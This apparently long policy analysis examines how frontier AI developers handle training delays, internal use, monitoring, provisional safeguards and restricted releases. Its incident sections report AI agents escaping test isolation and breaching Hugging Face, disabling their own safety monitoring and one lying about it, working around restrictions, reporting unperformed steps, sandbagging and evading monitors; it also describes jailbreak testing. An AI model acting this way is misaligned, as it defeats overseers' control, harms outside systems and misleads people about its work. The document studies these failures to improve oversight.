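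Amodei's claim that smaller-scale work won't make up most of the delay seems to conflict with this, but he and Lifland may be measuring different things. The next model could arrive several weeks late even if the research that leads to dangerous capabilities is only a few days behind. Lifland's number also depends on a speculative model of how AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so it has some reason to stress how little a short delay achieves. However, it volunteered that its estimate was probably too low.

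I would not judge the delay by those 2–3 days alone, one might object, because slowing progress was only part of its purpose.

Anthropic also wanted its security to be ready before it had a stronger model to protect. If the company could not have protected the new weights from theft in November but can in January, the delay avoided a dangerous period, even if later capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

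A rule meant to slow progress would have to restrict more than the next large training run. The AI Futures Project favours caps on the computing power companies use for AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

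Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would help, but less than other proposals. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it uses a concrete number. But a developer could build a very capable model that scores badly on purpose, for example by never using the letter Z. A perplexity limit also doesn't account for advances made outside pretraining. Anthropic's delay has the same gap, because it holds back a pretraining run while post-training and smaller experiments can continue.

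## Using the model inside the company

Developers usually give a new frontier model to their own staff first. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and published its analysis of the model's risks six weeks later, on April 7.

Few rules govern internal use at this stage. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse for a model that reaches the High threshold in biology only if the model is deployed externally. Google's rule on misuse is similar. California requires large developers to report the risks of internal use to the state but lets them choose the safeguards.

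The age of the rules is part of the explanation. Most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) points out that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents. A developer had little to fear from them until outsiders got access.

### What a model can do from inside

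Staff often have fewer restrictions than customers. Filters block dangerous requests from customers, but a researcher may need to see what the model does without the filters. Anthropic recommends in its current policy that once models can automate AI research, a developer should show that even a malicious employee with the widest possible access, including the chief executive, could not get significant help towards a catastrophe. Anthropic declared that threshold met in November, but it treats the recommendation as a goal for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was still building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which is easier than stopping someone who does it deliberately.

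The model can also act on the company's own systems. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how staff used Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried Anthropic. The company therefore could not argue that limited access alone made the model safe.

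A model used inside the company could, for example, do safety research badly on purpose, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of later models. None of this would hurt anyone immediately, but it could make a later catastrophe much more likely, because a more capable successor would inherit the damage and the developer would be relying on false evidence about the successor's safety. Unlike an ordinary product, a model that writes its developer's evaluation code takes part in its own testing.

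Anthropic estimated the risk from how likely the model was to attempt such an action and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. It concluded that the overall risk was very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and admitted that this standard of work would be inadequate for more capable models.

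Splitting the risk into the chance of an attempt and the chance of success is sensible as long as the two are independent. If each is 1%, the risk is one in 10,000. But a model disposed to cause harm might have raised its chance of success well above 1% if it had helped build the monitoring. The developer therefore needs to know which safeguards the model has worked on.

### Four levels of permission

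A developer can widen internal use in steps, and each step requires more evidence. The table lists four possible permissions from narrow to wide. Each permission applies only if the developer has already met the conditions in the rows above it.

| Permission | What the model may do | What the developer should show first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing only | Take tests on isolated machines | The isolation holds against this model, and staff can stop a test quickly |
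| Limited staff | Answer questions and draft code for a named group, without acting on company systems | Short tests reveal no sign of sabotage or hidden goals, and the company logs all use |
| General staff use | Act as an agent in company code and networks, while people check its work | Monitoring covers all agent use and catches planted examples of bad behaviour |
| Autonomous research | Run experiments and change training code for long periods with little review | An independent reviewer has accepted a safety argument for this use, based on evidence the model could not have altered |

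Developers need a substantive safety argument even for the first row, the narrowest permission, because it can involve the least restrained version of the model. They often remove safeguards for testing so that they can measure everything a model can do. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during this kind of test.

OpenAI took a similar approach in August, although it sorted by type of work rather than number of staff. After it found that Astra might be Critical, it kept many Astra workloads on hold until it could move them into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

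For the last row, the requirement should be at least as strict as the one OpenAI now proposes for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. An agent that changes real training code for weeks has wider access than most models have during training. Anthropic's policy also warns that once models do much of the work behind a risk assessment, reviewers need to consider whether a model has manipulated the key evidence.

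Even if a developer widens access to a model in steps, some problems will appear only in wider use, because a test group of twenty people gives the model far fewer kinds of work than a company of thousands does. The developer should therefore be able to narrow access again within hours.

### What the companies require

Anthropic's policy 3.4 allows staff to use a model before the company publishes its analysis, because the 30-day publishing period starts when Anthropic itself determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks. If staff start using a model on day 0 and Anthropic makes that determination on day 40, it must publish by day 70. By then, staff could have been using the model to help build its successor for ten weeks.

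Two other provisions limit the delay somewhat. For its regular risk reports, Anthropic automatically counts any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research as posing significantly greater risk, so it could not easily use a model that way and put off the determination. Each report must also explain how Anthropic has decided to use such models internally since the previous report, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. This review may well improve later decisions, but it can't undo harm that a model has already done.

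OpenAI's framework can require safeguards before internal use, depending on the kind of danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that at the High level in cybersecurity, large-scale internal deployment "probably" requires safeguards against misalignment. The framework should be clear enough that a careful reader doesn't have to guess. At the High level in self-improvement, which concerns how much a model helps OpenAI's own researchers, the commentary finds that the framework requires only security controls. These protect against theft, so the threshold most closely tied to internal use does little about what the model itself might do inside the company.

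At the Critical level, the safeguards that OpenAI requires during development should also cover internal use. The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ("may") permits but does not require risk assessment throughout a model's life, including during development.

OpenAI has gone further than these texts. After determining on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, it began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a serious security breach, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work.

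*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI can stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to pause. But if the August targets still apply, people may take up to an hour to give that order. A fast agent can do a great deal of damage in an hour, so the most serious alerts should stop the work automatically, before people investigate. OpenAI already halts a training job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

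For internal deployment, OpenAI lists alignment testing and close monitoring as its main protections.

Google's rule on high-risk internal use of models that could speed up AI research is the clearest of the three, because the use itself triggers the duty. Google still decides which uses are high-risk, though, and the rule does not cover internal misuse of a model that is dangerous in biology or cybersecurity.

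### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early versions could go straight into coding tools that act with little supervision. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic added a 24-hour review, described in the model's system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model and its test results).

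During those 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the model. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen kinds of checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's internal coding agents, checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed the findings before allowing staff to use the model as an agent.

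The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help with theft of the weights even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out or submitted proofs it had identified as wrong.

Anthropic later concluded that the review had not tested the model enough on long tasks, which worried it most. The short time available had encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, when staff were using the model under monitoring.

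*What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the security think tank IST, notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model. Staff were therefore working with a less reliable model than customers later received. A safety argument based on the finished model would have missed much of the risk.

Anthropic's monitoring software, which reads transcripts after the event, found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates are low, but if staff and their agents generated a million responses a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 attempts a day.

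Anthropic argued in April that its full assessment, which drew on much more than the first 24 hours, would probably have detected coherent misalignment. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, questioned in a post how reliable such assessments are. It added that these assessments are not yet critical, because models at the level of Mythos Preview seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That reasoning gives some reassurance about Mythos Preview but less about its successors.

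The review was still worth doing because, unlike the old practice, it gave Anthropic a chance to catch an openly hostile model before it could touch company code. On the scale above, though, a day of short tests supports use only by limited staff. Anthropic relied on those tests to allow agent use, which requires more evidence on that scale, and learned about the worst behaviour after that use began.

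### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November, Anthropic added a longer delay for one kind of internal use. The company will not use a model that advances the frontier for research into making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Safety and security work is exempt. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and has not made it a permanent commitment. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

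The wait starts when training ends and lasts a fixed number of days. During the wait, safety staff can test the model and security staff can use it to look for weaknesses in the company's defences. As Parekh describes it, Anthropic does not have to reach any particular test result before capabilities research begins. If the tests went badly on day 13, the company would need another rule, or its own judgement, to keep the model out of that research on day 15.

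Because the wait starts at the end of training, it may not cover earlier versions of the model. Staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development. If they can use an unfinished version of the next model for capabilities research, Anthropic may get much of the benefit before the wait begins. It could prevent this by applying the restriction to every version from the start of training until day 14.

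The exemption is reasonable, because a developer can't learn much about a model without using it, and the people who defend the company need good tools. But Anthropic listed sabotage of safety research among the main risks of Mythos Preview, and the model is allowed to do safety research from the first day. Anthropic should check that work especially closely until the safety argument is finished.

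Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. For example, Anthropic's alignment and reinforcement learning teams work together to repair faulty training environments (the simulated tasks in which models learn). A repaired environment makes cheating less rewarding, and probably also makes the next model better at the task. A company that wanted to use its model for capabilities research before finishing the safety argument could therefore describe much of that work as safety research.

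#### Whether 14 days is enough

Whether 14 days is enough depends on the test, but it should be plenty for detecting rare behaviour in short tasks. If a behaviour appears in a fraction *p* of completions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* completions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a 95% chance requires about 3/*p* completions.

At the 0.01% rate from Mythos Preview, that means about 30,000 completions, or 2,100 a day for 14 days. At 0.0002%, it means about 1.5 million, or 107,000 a day. A large developer can generate that many, but it is harder to make the tasks realistic enough that the model behaves as it would in ordinary use, and to have a monitor that recognises the behaviour when it happens.

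Long tasks are a bigger problem. If an agent works on a project for a week, testers can fit in only two projects one after the other. They can run many in parallel, but they will have little time to study the results and design better tests. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for comprehensive testing and a decision, and OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm its suspicion that Astra was Critical.

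Outside evaluators have even less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* cautions that an evaluator who receives access seven days before a launch may not have seven days to test. Evaluators here would also lose testing time if Anthropic spent the first few days preparing the model or arranging secure access.

Fourteen days also leaves little time for repairs, especially if a fault is found late. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for roughly a month while it overhauled the system. It flagged over 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

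A better rule would keep the 14 days as a minimum but also require that, before capabilities research starts, the company finish a stated set of tests, including some long tasks, and someone outside the research team accept the results. The company could then neither rush the tests nor ignore them.

Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Both numbers are medians from a very uncertain model. Lifland also sees the wait as useful practice, since a company that has tried a short wait will find a longer one easier to carry out.

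### Incidents in 2026

Several incidents this year began during internal testing or use. The most serious was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's models were taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

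The incident did little direct damage. Amodei worries that in 6–12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, and he runs a competitor, but he applies the warning to his own company too and thinks every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

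Anthropic had similar, less severe failures. On July 30, it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards in an outside evaluator's test environment, which someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that the same model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code.

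Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, which interpreted evidence to fit their existing conclusions and would take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It also accepted that the test set-up had misled the models, which were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. The company paused some tests and training, built a system to block escape attempts in real time, and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

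Both companies' failures occurred in areas they monitored less. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and its largest training runs, and Anthropic had given too little attention to evaluations. These failures are a reason to monitor every permission on the scale, including the narrowest.

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In June, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

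On October 20, OpenAI described two further cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's view that this could be "benign" over-persistence, though OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The effects were small, but the cases matter for internal use because monitoring is the main safeguard at that stage, and an agent that weakens it by mistake damages it as much as one that does so deliberately.

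Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, covers ordinary internal work as well as tests. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

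In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to a spam folder, so it probably wasted little police time. Fortune (2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". That is about four times as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait. A developer could complete the wait, find nothing wrong, and start capabilities research with a model that had already misbehaved.

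Outside assessors may shorten such delays. In September, Anthropic committed to giving embedded evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a similar programme, begun in November, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models.

Their access could matter even more if developers stop releasing their strongest models. On November 24, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others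 want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Anthropic is right about internal models. A company that never releases its strongest model avoids misuse by customers, but it need not apply any safeguard required only for release, even though the model keeps writing code and helping to train its successor.

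## Releasing the model with provisional safeguards

Releasing a model brings in revenue but also gives strangers a chance to misuse it. A developer whose required safeguards aren't ready therefore has a strong incentive to find quicker ones. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a clause for this situation.

### The interim-measures clause

The clause applied if a model needed the ASL-3 protections and Anthropic could not put them in place immediately. As with security, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could then approve interim measures that were faster or simpler, as long as they gave Anthropic "the same level of assurance" as the full standard. The policy gave three examples for a model in customers' hands:

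- blocking some of the model's responses
- switching to a less capable model in one subject
- making automated monitoring more sensitive

The two executives had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, but they did not need approval from either. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model, though it thought this unlikely.

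The clause matters most when a company discovers that a model it has already released is more dangerous than it thought. A company can hold back an unreleased model until the safeguards are ready, but customers may already depend on a released one. Under its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic would stop offering such a model to new customers while it checked the existing uses, but version 2.2 dropped that step.

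A footnote added that if several measures met the safety criteria, Anthropic would choose the one that changed the customer's experience least. This is a reasonable tie-breaker, since inconvenience alone doesn't make anyone safer. But the company may be very unsure which measures meet the criteria, and the measure customers notice least usually blocks the least.

### Whether a quick measure can give equal assurance

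Assurance is how confident a developer can justifiably be that its safeguards work. A new filter may be excellent, but it gives little assurance until someone has tested it.

To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria, which included mapping the threats, having skilled testers attack the system, and planning how to monitor it. Showing that an interim measure gives equal assurance seems to require much the same evidence. Anthropic could therefore save much time only by collecting less evidence, and the interim measure would then probably not give equal assurance.

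A blunt restriction can be easier to justify than a precise one because the developer has a simpler claim to prove. A developer that blocks all biology only has to show that its filter recognises biology. A precise filter has to distinguish a vaccine researcher's question from an attacker's, and experts may disagree about which is which.

| Measure | What the developer has to show | Main weakness |
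|---|---|---|
| Precise filter | It separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, even when attackers disguise them | Takes a long time to test |
| Block on a whole subject | It recognises the subject, even when attackers disguise it | Shuts out legitimate users |
| Weaker model for one subject | The switch happens reliably, and the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability | Attackers may avoid triggering the switch |
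| More sensitive monitoring | Staff or software can act before the user does harm | May come too late to stop an answer |

Switching to a weaker model is especially attractive because the developer may already have finished a safety argument for that model. The developer could then reuse that argument and concentrate on testing the switch.

Results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) give a rough idea of what a developer gains by blocking a whole topic rather than only its dangerous parts. OpenAI used a fast classifier to flag anything about biology and a slower reasoning model to decide whether the flagged material was dangerous. The classifier caught 96% of the biology in a sample resembling ordinary traffic, and the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material in a set of deliberately difficult examples.

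These tests used different material, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But the reasoning model receives only what the classifier flags, so the two stages together can never catch more than the classifier alone. If both rates held for the same dangerous requests, the two-stage filter would catch about 80% of them (0.96 × 0.84) and miss about 20%, while blocking everything the classifier flagged would miss only 4%.

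Blocking everything a classifier flags also stops many harmless requests. About a quarter of what OpenAI's classifier flagged was not about biology, and most of the rest presumably came from students, doctors and researchers with ordinary questions. A company that blocked all of it would soon be under pressure to block less, and Anthropic's footnote would have added to that pressure.

A blunt block also works only if the danger is confined to one subject. Biology is fairly easy to separate from a model's other uses, but hacking skill is closely tied to ordinary programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. A misaligned agent could do harm during almost any task. For hacking and misalignment, a quick measure probably can't provide equal assurance, so a developer has to limit who can use the model or wait.

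### The ASL-3 activation for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, its first use of them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company did not yet know whether the model needed them. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests related to biological weapons, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the biological-weapons threshold, but had determined that it did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections.

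Anthropic could act quickly because it had started early. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need, which it said let it develop and refine the protections before it needed them. It therefore applied the full standard to Opus 4 and did not have to argue that a substitute was just as good. Only its judgement about the model was provisional, and it reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

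The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material as it appears. Slower monitoring software looked for attacks that the classifiers had missed. Anthropic paid outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting ways around the classifiers and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for such methods. It exempted some vetted users who needed fuller answers. It also added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, such as requiring a second person's approval before an employee could access them.

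#### The safeguards report

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published in redacted form, Anthropic argued that these protections met its standard. The argument depends on the assumption that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. To get them, the novice would need a *universal jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards for most dangerous questions. The company therefore concentrated on making these jailbreaks hard to find and quick to fix.

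In a public challenge, testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four managed all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average, and each needed at least an estimated 33.

This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it works on Opus 4. The challenge tested earlier classifiers that blocked chemical-weapons questions, while the ones Anthropic put on Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons. The newer classifiers were also smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be easier to defeat.

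Anthropic tested the newer version more directly with 10,000 prompts, made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked 98.3% of the attacks that had drawn substantial detail out of the model in earlier outside testing, while an older system blocked 93.1%. Both tests used attacks that Anthropic already knew about, so new attacks might succeed more often.

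Another experiment tested how much a successful jailbreak helps. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a protected model plus a working jailbreak. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two, which scored about the same. The jailbreak seems to have made the model much less useful. With groups this small, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model, and Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak has this effect.

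Anthropic could train a new classifier against a reported jailbreak in 30–40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but deploying it sometimes took days. In one test, retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. It also made the classifiers block more harmless material, with the rate of wrongful blocks rising from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions.

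Anthropic expected effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which could mean 36 to 73 days a year. That is tolerable if an attacker needs continuous help for months, because Anthropic would keep blocking jailbreaks as they appeared. But if someone could get a usable plan in one long session, a single day would be enough. Anthropic left such short interactions out of its main analysis, though it expected its safeguards to reduce the risk from them too.

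Anthropic also had to decide how demanding its own standard was. The policy required protections "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, which the company took to mean significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon. Some reading like this was necessary because no filter can be perfect. But Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged whether it had been met, all while wanting to release the model.

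#### Later models

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, it announced that Sonnet 4 would have the ordinary ASL-2 protections because its gains on the weapons tests were more modest. The stricter presumption therefore did not automatically cover every new model.

More recent models are harder to compare. hugobowne notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)* that the policy that took effect in February 2026 no longer uses AI Safety Levels for its capability thresholds. When Anthropic assessed the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview under that policy, it took its safeguards into account and called the risk of catastrophe from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". This is more informative about the danger than a level number, but readers can't easily tell from it whether the protections are stricter than those on Opus 4.

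### OpenAI's precaution with ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. On July 17, 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, and Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the first model OpenAI had treated this way. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of High.

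OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together put a model over it. This is a good reason for caution, because a company that only checks whether each model is much more dangerous than the last can cross a threshold without seeing a large jump.

Seven experts tested a version of the model without safeguards and found that it could reduce days of research to minutes. But it also gave wrong details that could set back someone with some experience by months.

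Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member as saying that releasing the model without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't be sure of the danger. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision to use such protections as an example for other developers.

OpenAI's protections resembled Anthropic's. The two-stage filter checked all the agent's traffic, and the company could ban users who sought dangerous help. It also planned for a novice who would need weeks or months to make a weapon. Unlike Anthropic's main analysis, OpenAI's threat model also covered experts who might use the model's help to create or modify known biological threats.

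Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates submitted 179 conversations for review, and 16 of them exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits. The company either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. The institute had a large advantage over ordinary attackers because OpenAI let it see the filter's reasoning and the text of its rules. OpenAI patched all seven attacks and planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing. Finding the attacks before release was valuable, but OpenAI did not report a final round in which the same testers found nothing, which would have been the most reassuring result.

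OpenAI also gave people without biology training two quizzes on making biological agents. The average score on one was 45% without the AI agent and 51% with it, and on the other it was 38% without it and 37% with it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, so these results don't rule out a smaller one.

There was much less published evidence about protection against theft. High models needed stronger security as well as filters, but the commentary *ChatGPT Agent* criticized OpenAI for not stating whether it had put the required controls in place. It added that outsiders could hardly have checked such a claim.

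OpenAI later treated the GPT-5 model gpt-5-thinking the same way, again without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. A precaution can last through several models without anyone establishing whether the threshold was crossed. This is acceptable while the protections stay in place and remain adequate for newer models, but it becomes a problem if the company later cites the missing evidence of danger as a reason to relax them.

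Both companies were unsure whether their models had the dangerous ability, but they had the safeguards ready. Their own leaders had accepted the argument for those safeguards before release. A company faces a harder decision when its model clearly has the dangerous ability and the safeguards don't exist yet.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was in that position in early 2026. Its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance, and it could often work out how to exploit them.

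Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these abilities as the main reason for not making the model generally available. A footnote adds that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. Version 2.2 of the policy had listed cyber operations only as an ability to investigate, with limited or phased access as a possible response. Anthropic could therefore have released the model to everyone under its own rules, and another company with the same rules could have done so.

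#### Who had access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the restricted release, which the company announced on April 7. The launch partners were eleven organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners were to share information and good practice with each other where they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

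Restricted release works as a safeguard because the developer knows who the users are, limits what they may do and can cut them off. It also needs a narrower safety argument than general release. The developer has to show that the organisations given access are unlikely to cause a catastrophe under the agreed terms, but not that its filters would stop an anonymous attacker. If the model is capable of hacking, defenders can also use it to repair flaws before attackers get a comparable model.

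This protection depends on the partners' own controls. A contract can't physically prevent misuse, and an organisation with thousands of people may have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Vetting partners also does little about the model's own behaviour. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet, but warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable. An agent searching a bank's systems for flaws could damage them even if everyone at the bank was honest.

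Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project and published its risk analysis. Rules on when a developer must publish its risk analysis should count restricted release as release. Otherwise, a developer can share a model with dozens of large companies before it has to explain the risks to anyone else.

#### What Anthropic learned before wider release

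By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations to the project. These numbers show that the model was very useful to defenders, but not how much safer the software became, which depends on how many flaws people fixed before attackers could find them.

The project provided less evidence about safeguards for public use, because vetted defenders have little reason to attack a filter. A few months without incidents among them reveals little about how well the filter would stop criminals. Anthropic planned to get that evidence by testing new cyber safeguards on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk than Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Is Here (I Reviewed The System Card)*, by ao92265, reports that Opus 4.7 had the first of these safeguards.

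This order was sensible because attackers could expose weaknesses in the filters while the model behind them was less dangerous. The filters still needed fresh tests on the stronger model, since the same request may get far more from Mythos than from Opus.

Anthropic eventually offered that level of ability more widely through a separate line of models called Fable. As thezvi observes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company did not find it easy to release a model of this class, and it did so by adding safeguards and keeping the older Opus model available on the same terms as before.

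The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share an underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable's safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas, while vetted security and life-science organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* reports that Fable 5.1 either declines high-risk requests in risky areas or hands them to an Opus model, which is close to the second example in the old interim-measures clause.

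In October, Anthropic replaced its small partnership with a three-level access programme that security teams can apply for. It never made the unrestricted abilities of Mythos available to everyone. A restricted release can therefore lead to two lasting products, one for the public and one for vetted users, each with its own safety argument.

### A checklist for provisional safeguards

Anyone judging a provisional safeguard, inside or outside the company, can ask five questions:

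1. Which threat does it cover? The developer should name the likely attackers, the harm they could do and the routes it has left uncovered. A filter that stops novices from making weapons offers no protection against a misaligned agent, for instance.

2. What did the tests show? They should use the model and filters that customers will get. The developer should report the successful attacks as well as the failures, and have skilled testers try again after the last repair.

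3. How fast will the developer find and fix a failure? The answer has to be compared with the time an attacker needs. Five days may be fast enough against a weapons project that requires months of help, but much too slow against a cyberattack that takes an afternoon.

4. Can the developer reverse the release? A company that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos 5. Nobody can recall open weights, which anyone can download and copy. Because fine-tuning can strip out safeguards, policy 2.2 warned that a model with released weights might never pass the required attack tests. Developers should therefore not release weights during the interim period.

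5. When does the permission end? Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 but set no date for a decision, and the 90-day deadline for Project Glasswing applied to a public report, not to the partners' access. A provisional safeguard should have an expiry date, so that the developer has to finish the safety argument to keep the model on sale.

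## Pausing, withdrawing or holding back a model

If provisional safeguards aren't good enough, the developer has to stop doing something with the model. It has five main options.

| Action | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | The model gets no stronger and can't escape from a training environment | Theft or misuse of the version that already exists | Idle chips and a later next model |
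| Stop internal use | Accidents and sabotage inside the company | Theft of the weights | Slower research, including safety research |
| Withhold release | Misuse by outsiders | Harm during training and internal use | Lost sales |
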